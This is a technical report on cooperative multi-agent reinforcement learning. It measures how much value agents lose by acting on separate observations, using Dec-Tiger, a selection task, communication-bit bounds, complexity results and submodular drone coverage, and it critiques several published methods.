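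QMIX agents act independently, so QMIX has a learning loss of about 0.10 on top of the policy-class loss. DCG's result is harder to explain, since it is 0.121 above the maximum for independent agents. The paper attributes the excess to stochastic policies, finite samples and centralized training. But the maximum covers stochastic policies too, and centralized training can't take a decomposable policy past it. Sampling error is also unlikely to explain the excess unless the evaluation was small, since the standard error with 1,000 episodes would be about 0.015.

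A simpler explanation is that DCG agents don't act independently. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2019) represents the team's value as a sum of terms for single agents and pairs of agents. Before acting, the agents pass messages to find the joint action with the highest sum, and these messages depend on what the senders have observed.

Such a sum can solve the selection task perfectly. Suppose each agent that acts adds 3 + uᵢ to the total, and each pair that acts together subtracts 2. The total is then 4 plus the acting agents' numbers if two act, and 3 plus their numbers if one or three act. Since every number is below 1, the total is highest when the top two agents act. DCG's remaining shortfall must therefore come from imperfect learning or from message passing that misses the best joint action. Böhmer and colleagues note that message passing is certain to converge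 only on graphs without cycles.

Böhmer and colleagues measured the advantage of shared observations in a hunting game with eight agents and eight prey. At each step, a coin flip decides whether the reward for catching prey is 1 or -1. An indicator in one corner of the grid shows the result, but only to agents close to it. Independent agents can at best find the indicator and herd prey toward it. With DCG, one agent can watch the indicator while the others hunt. DCG came close to the best possible return, and the four methods with independent execution did much worse. Böhmer and colleagues attribute the difference to the wider class of policies available when actions can depend on several agents' observations.

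### What the attention layer carries

An Action-Graph Policy chooses actions in four steps:

1. For every agent i and every action a, a small neural network turns the agent's observation and the action into a list of numbers, called a node. Six agents with two actions each give 12 nodes.
2. An attention layer replaces each node with a weighted average of all 12, using learned weights that depend on the nodes' contents. The experiments used two such layers.
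3. Each agent averages its own two updated nodes into a "coordination context", κᵢ.
4. A second network scores each of the agent's actions from its observation and κᵢ, and the agent takes the action with the highest score.

The agents choose simultaneously, without seeing each other's choices. But the nodes made in the first step contain the agents' private numbers, and the attention layer mixes them, so κᵢ and therefore agent i's action can depend on all six numbers. In this report's terms, the policy is action-factored but not decomposable.

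An agent that sees all six numbers can count how many of the others have higher numbers and act if there are fewer than two. These separate, deterministic rules succeed every time, so the best action-factored policy has a value of 1. The method reaches 95.7%, a learning loss of 0.043. The experiment compares agents that have their teammates' information with agents that mostly lack it, so it gives no evidence that choosing independently itself lowers performance.

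*Action-Graph Policies* acknowledges that its agents exchange learned messages at execution, and calls this a minimal relaxation of independence. *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter label for a similar design, in which attention over all the agents' observations feeds into their actions. It calls this "centralized execution" and says that it requires full communication. It also offers a version that uses attention only in training, after which the agents act alone.

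The paper's ablations have the same problem. Removing either the links between different agents' nodes or the entire graph reduced performance to about the level of the independent baselines. But both changes also removed each agent's access to the other agents' numbers, without which no method can exceed 0.329. These results rule out extra network capacity as the explanation, but they don't show that a graph over actions is needed. A useful control would be an ordinary network that reads all six numbers and has no action graph. A third variant kept the graph but used policy gradients instead of Q-learning, and its performance stayed high.

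A second version of the task subtracts 0.5 when two agents whose numbers differ by less than 0.1 both act. The new method succeeded about 96% of the time, while all the baselines did worse than before. The top two numbers are this close in 47% of episodes, but choosing them still earns 0.5, compared with −1 or less for any other choice, so the best joint policy doesn't change. Independent agents should become more cautious. If they all use the same threshold for acting, the one with the highest expected reward rises from 0.67 to about 0.75, and its success rate falls from 33% to 30%. The paper attributes the baselines' decline to relative overgeneralization, but a small part of it is the right response to the penalty.

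The proofs in *Action-Graph Policies* also obscure the role of information. The paper correctly states that its policy class is strictly larger than the class of independent policies, as the two-agent selection task proves. But the paper's own proof uses a game in which the agents observe nothing. The network then receives the same input every time, so each κᵢ is constant and the joint policy is a product of independent rules. Another proof has the network generate a shared random number from these constant inputs, which a deterministic network cannot do.

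The same researchers, Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026), later focused on sharing observations in *SACHI*, which uses one node per agent instead of one per action. They describe coordination failure as an "information bottleneck" and say their method needs no explicit communication protocol because coordination takes place inside the shared network. But that network needs every agent's observation before it can compute anyone's action, so physically separate agents would still have to transmit their observations.

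Their results also show that a learning loss can easily be mistaken for an effect of missing information. In a game where a team must hide its target from an adversary, SACHI scored 85.0, QTRAN 79.8 and QMIX 10.5. QTRAN and QMIX are both value-decomposition methods whose agents act independently, so a decomposable policy can score about 80, and nearly all of QMIX's shortfall relative to SACHI is learning loss. Gupta and colleagues instead say that QMIX and similar methods fail in this game because their agents can't use each other's states.

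### Closing the gap with a few bits

In the two-agent task, one bit of communication removes half of the loss. Agent 2 acts if its number is above 1/2 and tells agent 1 to do the opposite. Given u₂, this choice is correct with probability max(u₂, 1 − u₂), which averages 3/4.

The success rate rises quickly as the agents exchange more bits. Agent 1 can send the first k binary digits of its number, and agent 2 then decides who should act and replies with one bit. Agent 2 has to guess only if both numbers start with the same k digits, which happens with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and its best guess is then wrong a quarter of the time. With k = 5, the agents exchange six bits in total and succeed 99.2% of the time.

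No fixed number of bits guarantees success, because the two numbers can be arbitrarily close. If the agents can keep communicating, each can send one binary digit per round until their digits differ. The digits differ with probability 1/2 in each round, so the agents need two rounds, or four bits, on average.

Wireless networks use a similar procedure for larger groups. *An Information Theoretic Point of View to Contention Resolution* (2013) analyzes a version in which devices with signals above 1 − 1/n transmit, and a base station announces whether none, one or several did. Unless exactly one did, the devices adjust the threshold and try again. The first round is the best decomposable policy for m = 1, and the announcements supply the information that this policy lacks. Finding the best device takes an average of two rounds with two devices and fewer than 2.507 with any number.

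Ren, Boyle and colleagues (2014), in *Overhead Performance Tradeoffs*, study a controller that needs to identify the user with the largest value. If each user reports only once and the controller must make no errors, identifying only the winner usually saves at most two bits in total compared with collecting every value, however many users there are. Letting the controller and users exchange messages back and forth can save far more.

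In the experiment with six agents, the team can achieve a success rate above 95.7% if each agent broadcasts one byte containing the first eight binary digits of its number. The team can then choose the wrong agents only if the second- and third-highest numbers share all eight digits. This requires them to be less than 1/256 apart, which happens in 2.3% of episodes. Broadcasting these 48 bits therefore raises the success rate from at most 32.9% to at least 97.7%.

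### Naming a symbol that only a teammate sees

Even a team of two can lose almost everything by acting independently. Suppose agent 1 sees one of M equally likely symbols, and agent 2, who sees nothing, must name it. The team earns 1 if agent 2 is right and 0 otherwise. With pooled information, the team always earns 1. Without it, agent 2 names each symbol k with some fixed probability qₖ, and the expected reward is

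Σₖ (1/M) × qₖ = 1/M.

The policy-class loss is 1 − 1/M. Since M can be arbitrarily large, there is no constant c > 0 for which the best decomposable policy always earns at least c times the joint optimum. Any such guarantee requires assumptions about the rewards, the observations or how the agents affect each other.

A message of b bits can take 2ᵇ values, so agent 2 can name at most 2ᵇ different symbols, and the team's value rises to 2ᵇ/M, capped at 1. Closing the gap takes log₂ M bits, rounded up. For a million symbols that is 20 bits, and with 19 the team would still fail about 48% of the time.

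If agent 1 has an action that agent 2 can observe, the agents can send such a message without leaving the decomposable class. In one task in *SACHI*, a speaker sees which landmark is the target but cannot move, and a listener can move but doesn't know the target. The speaker can broadcast a symbol as its action, which the listener observes. SACHI, which also passes the speaker's observation to the listener through its network, scored −17.2, and QMIX, which relies on the symbol alone, scored −18.5. The difference is less than twice its standard error.

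## Two agents and a hidden tiger: acting on separate observation histories

In the selection task, each agent receives one private signal and acts once. When a task lasts several steps, each agent builds up a private history and must judge both the state of the world and what its teammate has probably concluded from a different history. The standard example is the decentralized tiger problem, or Dec-Tiger, which *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) adapted from an older single-agent puzzle. Its short versions can be solved by hand, and the loss from acting separately is large.

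### The problem

Two agents stand in a corridor with two doors. One door hides a tiger and the other a treasure, and both arrangements are equally likely. At each step, each agent either listens, opens the left door, or opens the right door. If both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85 and on the wrong side with probability 0.15, independently of the other agent.

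| Joint action | Team reward |
| --- | --- |
| Both open the treasure door | 20 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | 9 |
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

When either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side, both agents hear a meaningless random sound, and the episode continues. The agents cannot see each other's actions or the reward, so an agent that listens while its teammate opens a door does not know that the tiger may have moved.

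### Why separate agents have to be cautious

With a single decision, the team does best by listening, for a reward of −2. If both agents opened the same door blindly, the reward would average (20 − 50)/2 = −15.

With two decisions, both agents should listen first. Suppose they can then pool what they heard. They heard the same side with probability 0.745, and in that case they are right 97% of the time, so they open the other door. If they heard different sides, they listen again. The expected total is

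−2 + 0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 2 = 10.8.

Agents that can't share what they hear receive the same observations as agents that can, but neither knows whether the other heard the tiger on the same side. If each opens the door that its own observation suggests is safe, they open different doors 25.5% of the time, and the average reward on the second step is −12.2. If only one agent does this and the other always listens, the second-step average is −7.5. Their best option is for both to listen again, which gives a total reward of −4 over the two steps.

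With three decisions, the best separate policies have each agent listen twice, then open a door only if it heard the tiger behind the other door both times. The pooled team also listens twice, then opens a door unless the four sounds split evenly. Both teams lose 4 in reward by listening twice and hear the same sounds, so they differ only in the last decision.

| What the agents heard | Probability | Last reward, separate | Last reward, pooled |
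| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both heard the correct side twice | 0.5220 | 20 | 20 |
| One heard the correct side twice, the other heard both sides | 0.3685 | 9 | 20 |
| Both heard both sides | 0.0650 | −2 | −2 |
| One heard the correct side twice, the other the wrong side twice | 0.0325 | −100 | −2 |
| One heard the wrong side twice, the other heard both sides | 0.0115 | −101 | −50 |
| Both heard the wrong side twice | 0.0005 | −50 | −50 |

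The last decision averages 9.2 for the separate agents and 17.0 for the pooled team, a loss of 7.8. About half the loss (4.1) comes from the second row, where a convinced agent opens the treasure door alone. Another 3.2 comes from the rare episodes in which the agents are convinced of opposite tiger locations.

With four decisions, the separate agents listen three times and open a door only if all three sounds agree. They earn 4.8, which is less than with three decisions. The third sound improves the last decision by 1.6, but listening for it reduces the reward by 2, and the agents can't skip a step. They could instead open a door after two matching sounds and spend the last step listening, but that earns only 3.2. The pooled team earns 22.7. It can usually open a door after listening once, and both agents then know that the tiger has moved, so they can start again together.

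### The loss by number of decisions

Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2008, posted online in 2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, computed the exact optimum for separate agents as 5.1908 with three decisions and 4.8028 with four. They proved that the team's best value never rises when agents wait longer for each other's observations, from no delay (pooling at once) to a delay that lasts the whole episode (acting separately). The other values below come from working backward with Bellman's equation, using the probability that the tiger is on the left as the state.

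| Decisions | Separate | Shared one step late | Pooled at once | Policy-class loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 2 | −4.0 | −4.0 | 10.8 | 14.8 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 8.8 | 13.0 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 11.0 | 22.7 | 17.9 |

The loss falls at three decisions because separate agents need at least that many to open a door profitably. Over a long episode, the pooled team earns an average reward of about 6.5 per step. Separate agents can average at least 1.7 by repeating the three-step plan, so the loss grows by at most about 4.8 per step.

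Sharing each sound after a one-step delay still removes 46% of the loss with three decisions and 35% with four. Unreliable sharing also helps. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) defines a version of the problem in which, when both agents listen, they have a 75% chance of exchanging histories. If the attempt comes before the next decision and the agents know whether it succeeded, the best value with two decisions and the rewards above rises from −4 to 7.1.

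### Other small benchmarks

In Skewed Dec-Tiger, the tiger starts on the left with probability 0.8. With four decisions, the best separate policies have both agents open the right door immediately, for an average reward of 6, and then follow the three-step plan. The first move avoids confusion because each agent knows that the other will open the same door.

In Recycling Robots, two robots each see their own battery level, high or low. A robot can collect a small can alone for a reward of 2, while a big can gives a reward of 5 but takes both robots. A high battery drops to low with probability 0.3 when a robot searches for a small can and 0.5 when it searches for a big one. *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (2024) reports values for this problem and for Broadcast Channel, in which two network nodes share a line and earn 1 for each message that gets through without a collision.

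| Problem | Decisions | Separate | Pooled | Policy-class loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skewed Dec-Tiger | 3 | 5.8 | 16.8 | 11.0 |
| Skewed Dec-Tiger | 4 | 11.2 | 23.7 | 12.5 |
| Recycling Robots | 100 | 308.8 | 328.4 | 19.6 |
| Broadcast Channel | 100 | 90.8 | At most 95.6 | At most 4.8 |

The Broadcast Channel figure is only a bound because it is calculated as if the nodes see the complete state, which may contain more information than their pooled observations. The robots' pooled observations do reveal the complete state, which consists of their two battery levels.

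The robots lose only 6% of their average reward by acting separately. In the long run, separate robots do best to ignore the big cans. Each collects small cans while its battery is high and recharges when it is low, so it is charged 10/13 of the time and the team averages 2 × 2 × 10/13 = 3.08 per step. Robots that know each other's battery levels go for a big can whenever both are charged, and average 3.27. If separate robots went for big cans whenever they were charged, they would often arrive alone and would average only 2.22. As in Dec-Tiger, they give up a valuable joint action because they can't tell when the other is ready for it. But here collecting small cans is nearly as good, whereas an agent in Dec-Tiger that doesn't open a door earns nothing.

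### What it takes to store a history-based policy

A deterministic policy for one agent is a tree. The root holds the first action, each observation leads down a different branch, and the node at the end of the branch holds the next action. The tree doesn't need to record the agent's own past actions, because the agent can work them out from its observations. If each agent has |O| possible observations, one agent's tree for H decisions has

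1 + |O| + |O|² + … + |O|ᴴ⁻¹ = (|O|ᴴ − 1)/(|O| − 1)

nodes. A tree over pooled observations branches |O|ⁿ ways at each step instead.

| Decisions | Nodes in one agent's tree | Nodes in the pooled tree | Possible trees for one agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 27 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 | 2,187 |
| 4 | 15 | 85 | 14.3 million |
| 10 | 1,023 | 349,525 | About 10⁴⁸⁸ |

For four decisions, the two agents' separate policy trees have 30 nodes in total, while the pooled team's tree has 85. Each extra agent multiplies the number of branches in the pooled tree but adds only one tree of the same size to the decomposable policy. Both policies grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

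The pooled team may not need its tree, because it only needs to know how likely each state is, given everything the team has heard. In Dec-Tiger, these probabilities depend only on how many more times the agents have heard the tiger on the left than on the right since a door last opened. If the difference is k, the odds that the tiger is on the left are (0.85/0.15)ᵏ to 1. The four-step policy is then a short list of values of k at which to open a door. A separate agent can calculate odds the same way from what it has heard itself, but it also has to predict what its teammate will do, and in general that prediction can depend on the agent's entire history.

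### Why the smaller policy is harder to find

The best pooled policy is far easier to find than the best pair of separate trees, even though four decisions allow 9⁸⁵, or about 10⁸¹, pooled policies and only 3³⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁴, pairs of trees. Each node of the pooled tree stands for one complete set of sounds, so a planner can work backward and choose the best joint action at each node without reconsidering the others. A node in agent 1's tree stands for one history of agent 1 combined with every possible history of agent 2. A single action has to serve in all those cases, and the best action depends on what agent 2 does in each. The same is true for agent 2's tree, so the planner can't choose actions one node at a time.

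Oliehoek and colleagues searched for separate policies with multi-agent A*, which builds pairs of policies one step at a time and discards a partial pair if even an optimistic estimate of its total is below the total of the best complete pair found so far. Pooled values make good optimistic estimates because separate agents can't exceed them. For four decisions, computing the pooled values took 0.13 seconds, while the search that used them took 5,961 seconds and went through 560 million partial pairs. The same search took 0.02 seconds for three decisions. Values that assume sharing with a one-step delay are closer to what separate agents can achieve, and using them cut the four-decision search to 3,208 seconds. Using values that assume the tiger is visible lengthened it to five days.

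Improving one agent at a time takes less computation. Nair and colleagues fix one agent's policy, find the best reply for the other, then switch, until neither can improve. In three-step Dec-Tiger, this works well even when both agents start by always listening, which earns −6. Agent 1's best reply is to open a door after two matching sounds, which raises the total to −0.3. Agent 2's best reply is then to do the same, which raises the total to the optimum of 5.2. But the method can also stop at a suboptimal pair of policies that neither agent can improve alone, as learners do in the Climb Game. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) adapts a variant of the method to large problems in which actions have predictable effects, and presents the result as a practical solver.

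If the agents are interchangeable, a planner can also save work by tracking how many agents follow each policy rather than which ones. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) develops this idea, called "policy counting", and uses Dec-Tiger as an example. With two agents, policy counting can at most halve the number of policy pairs, but with n agents it can reduce the number of combinations by a factor of up to n!, which is about 3.6 million for ten agents.

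### The complexity results

These savings don't remove the worst case. When the number of decisions is fixed and no larger than the number of states, planning with pooled observations is PSPACE-complete. The memory required grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, although planning may take exponential time. Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein proved in 2002 that the decentralized problem is NEXP-complete, even with two agents. NEXP contains the problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. The best known methods for the hardest of these problems search through the possible solutions, which takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

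A decentralized policy fits this description because it is a set of exponentially large trees that a computer can check by running through every history. The harder part of the proof is showing that planning for two agents can encode any other problem in NEXP. Bernstein and colleagues did this with a tiling puzzle, in which the task is to decide whether a square board can be filled with tiles of given types while following rules about which types may be neighbors.

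They turned the puzzle into a task for two agents, which works roughly as follows:

1. The environment picks a square for each agent and reveals its coordinates to that agent alone, one binary digit at a time.
2. Each agent names a tile for its square.
3. The team loses a point if the squares are the same and the tiles differ, or if the squares are neighbors and the tiles break a rule.

Neither agent knows which square the other has, so each must have an answer ready for every square, and the answers must agree. The agents can be certain of losing nothing only if they have agreed on a legal tiling of the entire board. Identifying a square on a 1,024 by 1,024 board takes only 20 binary digits, but a policy for that board has to fix more than a million tiles. The environment stays small because it doesn't have to store the squares, only track whether they are the same or neighbors as it sends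 the digits.

Pooling the observations makes the task easy. Suppose the board includes a row of three squares, there are two types of tile, A and B, and the only legal pair is A with B on its right. No tiling exists, because the middle square would have to be B to follow the first and A to precede the third. Agents who know both squares can still answer A and B whether they are asked about the first and second squares or the second and third. Agents who each see only their own square have to give the middle square the same tile in both cases, so they sometimes lose a point.

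Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein proved in 2003 that finding a decentralized policy guaranteed to be within a given distance of the optimum is also NEXP-complete, so accepting a slightly worse policy doesn't lower the worst-case complexity.

### Policies with limited memory

Instead of a full history, an agent can keep a small memory, usually a finite-state controller with a fixed set of nodes. Each node specifies an action, and each observation determines which node comes next. Unlike the branches of a tree, transitions between nodes can lead back to earlier ones, so a controller of fixed size can run for any number of steps.

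The three-step plan for Dec-Tiger gives a controller with six nodes per agent: a starting node, one for each possible first sound, and one each for "left twice", "right twice" and "one of each". After the third action, the agent returns to the starting node, whatever it hears. It loses nothing by returning here, because either someone has opened a door and moved the tiger, or both agents heard one sound from each side and have learned nothing. Over 99 steps, the controller earns 33 × 5.19 = 171. A full policy tree for 99 decisions would have about 6 × 10²⁹ nodes.

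The plan would not work with a smaller memory. An agent that remembers only the latest sound it heard is never more than 85% sure where the tiger is, and two such agents can do no better than listen forever, at −2 per step. Over 99 steps, the team earns −198 instead of 171, which illustrates Amato's warning about policies that use only the latest observation.

It is hard to know in advance how many nodes a controller needs. The best controller of a given size can be arbitrarily worse than the best history-based policy. When an episode has no end, an optimal policy may need unlimited memory, and no algorithm can solve every such problem exactly, even for a single agent. Randomness can help when memory is limited, although a team with full histories never needs it. Good controllers are also hard to find, and many methods reach only local optima, so a small controller can lose value through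 imperfect learning as well as forgetting.

*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) takes this approach with an algorithm guaranteed to converge. It compares finite-memory policies with solvers that use full histories on Dec-Tiger, Recycling Robots and two much larger benchmarks.

### When a short summary loses nothing

Some problems have optimal policies that don't need the full history. Dibangoye, Buffet and Simonin (2015), in *Structural Results for Cooperative Decentralized Control Models*, give two conditions under which an agent can replace its history with a summary, given its teammates' policies:

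- The current summary, the agent's action and its new observation are enough to predict the next summary.
- The summary predicts the expected reward of each action as well as the full history does.

Either condition alone is too weak. In their example, three agents with noisy sensors try to reach a goal. The probability of being at the goal is enough to predict the immediate reward, but not to predict its own value one step later.

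In Dec-Tiger, the number of times an agent has heard the tiger on each side meets both conditions as long as both agents keep listening until the last decision. An agent learns the same thing about the tiger, and about its teammate's sounds, from hearing left and then right as from hearing right and then left. One agent's policy for four decisions therefore needs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 entries instead of 15. For H decisions it needs H(H + 1)/2, which grows quadratically instead of exponentially. If an agent may open a door partway through, the order of the sounds matters again, because earlier sounds may refer to the tiger's old position.

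Dibangoye and colleagues also prove that a planner can sometimes use much less memory than the policies need. To compare plans, the planner normally stores an expected future reward for every combination of a hidden state and the agents' histories. If rewards depend only on the state, one number per state is enough. If the team's reward is a sum of separate rewards for each agent, the planner can keep a separate value function for each agent, with one number per state. In both cases, the agents may still have to act on their full histories.

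Dec-Tiger narrowly fails the second condition. Four of its six joint rewards are the sum of one value per agent: −1 for listening, 10 for opening the treasure door and −100 for opening the tiger's door. The other two rewards differ from that sum. When both agents open the tiger's door, the reward is −50, but the sum would be −200. When they open different doors, the reward is −100, but the sum would be −90.

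A much larger simplification is possible when agents affect each other only through the reward and each sees its own local state. Goldman and Zilberstein proved in 2004 that the complexity then drops from NEXP to NP, where solutions are short enough to check in polynomial time. Given its current state, an agent's past states add no information about its own future or its teammates, so its best policy needs only the current state and the time step. In Recycling Robots, which has this structure, each robot needs two entries per step, one for each battery level. The same 100 decisions therefore take 200 entries, compared with about 10³⁰ nodes in a full policy tree.

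## Drones covering an area: how much of the joint optimum independent policies keep

The two robots that collect cans lose only 6% by acting separately, but that figure is for one small problem. For drones watching an area, Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, some set of separate policies always earns at least half the joint optimum, and that an algorithm can find such a set in time that grows polynomially with the number of drones. Like the robots, each drone moves independently, sees its own location and affects the others only through the reward. The guarantee also depends on a further condition on the reward, called submodularity.

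Like the robots, a drone needs only its current location and the time step to choose its actions. Dibangoye, Amato and Doniec (2012) prove in *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* that this holds whatever policies its teammates follow.

### Diminishing returns

Chen and colleagues write the reward at each step as

r(s, a) = f({(s₁, a₁), …, (sₙ, aₙ)}),

where f gives a number from 0 to 1 to any set of state-action pairs. They assume that f is monotone, meaning that adding a pair never lowers it, and submodular, meaning that a pair adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set that contains it:

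f(A ∪ {x}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {x}) − f(B) whenever A ⊆ B and x is not in B.

Counting the objects in view satisfies both conditions. Suppose a drone at X sees objects 1, 2 and 3, a drone at Y sees 3 and 4, and a drone at Z sees 4 and 5. If the team has only a drone at X, sending another to Z raises the count from 3 to 5. If it already has drones at X and Y, sending one to Z raises the count only from 4 to 5, because the drone at Y already sees object 4. (Dividing by the total number of objects keeps f between 0 and 1.)

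Many of the rewards in earlier examples are not submodular, because an agent can add more to a larger team than to a smaller one. One robot alone gets nothing at a big can, but a second robot adds 5. In the symbol game, a guess adds nothing without a symbol to match. Because this reward is not submodular, the loss in the symbol game can grow without limit.

### Planning for one drone at a time

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, Greedy Policy Optimization, assumes that the planner knows how each drone moves. It works as follows:

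1. Plan for drone 1 as if it were alone. Its reward for each location and action is f of that single pair, and working backward with Bellman's equation gives its best policy.
2. Simulate N flights of drone 1 under this policy and record its location and action at each step.
3. Score each location, action and time step for drone 2 by how much it would add, on average, to what drone 1 covers in the recorded flights. Use these scores as rewards and solve Bellman's equation for drone 2.
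4. Simulate N flights of drone 2. Then plan for drone 3 by what it adds to the first two, and so on through drone n.

If a harbor contains eight objects and drone 1 is above it at step 3 in 70% of the flights, drone 2 can expect to add 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 objects by being there at that step. Each drone's planning problem has only |S| states, so the algorithm never has to list the |S|ⁿ joint states.

Theorem 1 gives the guarantee. Let V* be the joint optimum and V the value of the policies the algorithm returns. If

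N = (1/(2ε²)) × ln(2n|S||A|H/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ,

V ≥ V*/2 − εnH.

For ten drones, ten locations, five actions and 20 time steps, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(400,000) ≈ 12.9, so the algorithm needs about 64,500 simulated flights per drone. Scoring every location, action and step for drones 2 to 10 then takes about 580 million evaluations of what a drone would add, which an ordinary computer can easily do. The finished policy is a list of 2,000 actions.

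The additive error is 0.01 × 10 × 20 = 2, and the team can earn at most 20. If the joint optimum is 16, the theorem guarantees only 6, and if it is 4 or less, the theorem guarantees nothing. Cutting the error to 0.2 takes 100 times as many flights.

The proof of the sampling error also has a gap, because it treats drone 1's recorded flights as independent of drone 2's policy, although the algorithm used those flights to choose that policy. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the algorithm and avoids this problem by simulating new flights for all the earlier drones before planning for each new one. For ten drones, this takes 45 batches of flights instead of 9.

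When the reward only counts objects, the planner doesn't need to simulate. Drones with separate policies and independent movements have independent locations at every step, so the probability that no earlier drone sees an object is the product of each earlier drone's probability of missing it. The planner can compute each of these probabilities exactly, which removes the additive error.

### Why the greedy team keeps at least half

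The proof uses two hypothetical teams that fly at the same time without affecting each other. One follows the greedy policies and the other follows the best joint policy. We count what the two teams cover together, ignoring sampling error for now.

If we add the optimal drones to the greedy team, the combined team's reward is at least V* because f is monotone, so the reward rises by at least V* − V. When we add them one at a time, submodularity implies that optimal drone i raises the reward by no more than it would if added to greedy drones 1 to i − 1 alone.

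What it would add to those greedy drones depends only on how often optimal drone i is in each state and takes each action, since the two teams fly independently. A separate policy can reproduce those frequencies (the argument comes below). The algorithm considered that policy when it planned for drone i, and picked one that adds at least as much. So optimal drone i adds no more than greedy drone i did. Summed over all the drones, the greedy contributions come to V. Therefore

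V* − V ≤ V,

and V is at least V*/2. Errors in the estimated scores add at most 2εH per drone to the right-hand side, which produces the εnH in the theorem.

This argument holds for any joint policy, including one in which every drone's action depends on every other drone's location. It also holds for any order in which the algorithm processes the drones.

If the drones don't know how they move, they have to learn it by flying. Chen and colleagues give a second algorithm for this, which adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. Over T episodes, its total reward falls short of half the joint optimum by at most the order of H²n|S|√(|A|T) + |S|²|A|H³n² log T, so the average shortfall per episode goes to zero. With ten drones and the numbers above, the bound falls below the trivial limit of 10 per episode only after roughly a billion episodes, even with its constants and one of its logarithmic factors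 left out. Chen and colleagues report no experiments, so they don't show how much faster the algorithm learns in practice.

### What the factor of one half measures

The gap between V* and V is the sum of the policy-class loss and the greedy algorithm's learning loss, and either could in principle account for all of it.

In a one-step episode, any loss relative to the joint optimum comes from the algorithm. The drones start from a known joint state, so the joint optimum is a fixed list of actions, one per drone. Each drone can memorize its own entry, so the policy-class loss is zero. But finding the best list is NP-hard. Chen and colleagues show that the task is the same as the standard combinatorial optimization problem of picking one item from each of several groups to maximize a monotone submodular function.

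The greedy algorithm can lose nearly half the reward here. Suppose area A contains 11 objects and area B contains 10, and drone 1 can reach either area but drone 2 can reach only A. The algorithm plans for drone 1 first and sends it to A. Drone 2 then adds nothing, and the team sees 11 objects instead of 21. Planning for drone 2 first would have let the team see all 21, but in a large problem there is no quick way to find the right order. Chen and colleagues note that more elaborate algorithms guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the optimum for this one-step problem, but need much more computation.

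The policy-class loss is also zero in longer episodes if the drones always move as commanded. From a known starting joint state, a deterministic joint policy then produces the same sequence of actions every time, so each drone can store its own part of the sequence. It does not need to observe its teammates' locations, because they are predictable at every step.

### A gust of wind

Unpredictable movement is what makes separate policies worse. Suppose wind blows drone 1 over the left or the right cell with equal probability, and drone 2 then picks one of the two cells to cover. With pooled information, drone 2 always takes the empty cell and the team covers 2 cells. Without it, drone 2 picks the cell that drone 1 already covers half the time, whatever its rule, so the team covers

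½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5

cells on average. The policy-class loss is 0.5, a quarter of the joint optimum. No planning algorithm can recover it, though a one-bit message from drone 1 would.

### How large the policy-class loss can get

Chen and colleagues don't bound the policy-class loss separately, but one can derive a bound from their assumptions by copying each drone's behavior under the joint optimum and then working out how much the team loses because the copies don't coordinate.

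Let dᵢ,ₕ(s, a) be the probability that, under the best joint policy, drone i is in state s and takes action a at step h. Give drone i the separate rule

πᵢ,ₕ(a | s) = dᵢ,ₕ(s, a) / Σₐ′ dᵢ,ₕ(s, a′),

which is how often the drone takes action a when it is in state s, averaged over everything its teammates might be doing. At step 1 the drone is in the same state as before, so it takes each action with the same probability as before. Its next location depends only on its own state and action, so its location at step 2 also has the same distribution, and so on to step H. Each drone, taken alone, behaves just as it does under the joint optimum.

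Chen and colleagues also use this step in their proof, but their formula for the separate rule adds up the joint policy's probabilities without weighting each joint state by its probability, so the results don't generally sum to 1. The weighted rule above corrects this. Zolfimoselo and colleagues prove a version of the step for policies with memory.

What the copies lose is coordination. Take one object at one step, and let qᵢ be the probability that drone i sees it. Under the joint policy, the team sees the object with probability at most q₁ + … + qₙ, and at most 1. When the drones are independent, the probability is

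1 − (1 − q₁) × … × (1 − qₙ).

For a given sum of the qᵢ, this is smallest when they are all equal. Working out that case shows that the independent team's probability of seeing the object is at least 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ times the coordinated team's. Summing over objects and steps gives the same factor for the total reward. The factor is 0.75 for two drones and 0.651 for ten, and it falls toward 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632 as n grows. Two drones that count objects therefore lose at most a quarter of the joint optimum, and they lose exactly a quarter in the wind example.

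For other monotone submodular rewards, the second step needs a theorem from Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2009), in *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization*. They study how much the expected value of a function of a random set can drop if items are instead included independently, each with its original probability. They call the worst-case ratio the correlation gap and show that it is at most e/(e − 1) for monotone submodular functions. *Combinatorial Prophet Inequalities* (2016) credits the inequality to work from 2007, which proved it without using the term "correlation gap".

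The theorem doesn't quite match the drones. It puts each state-action pair in or out of the set independently, so a single drone could contribute several pairs or none. A real drone contributes exactly one. But this can only help the team, because returns diminish: several pairs from one drone are together worth no more than the sum of what each would add separately. So the theorem's bound still holds, and

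best decomposable value ≥ (1 − 1/e) × joint optimum.

Restricting the drones to independent policies loses at most 1/e, or about 37%, of the joint optimum. If the greedy algorithm reaches exactly half the joint optimum, at least 13 points of the 50-point shortfall come from the algorithm rather than the restriction.

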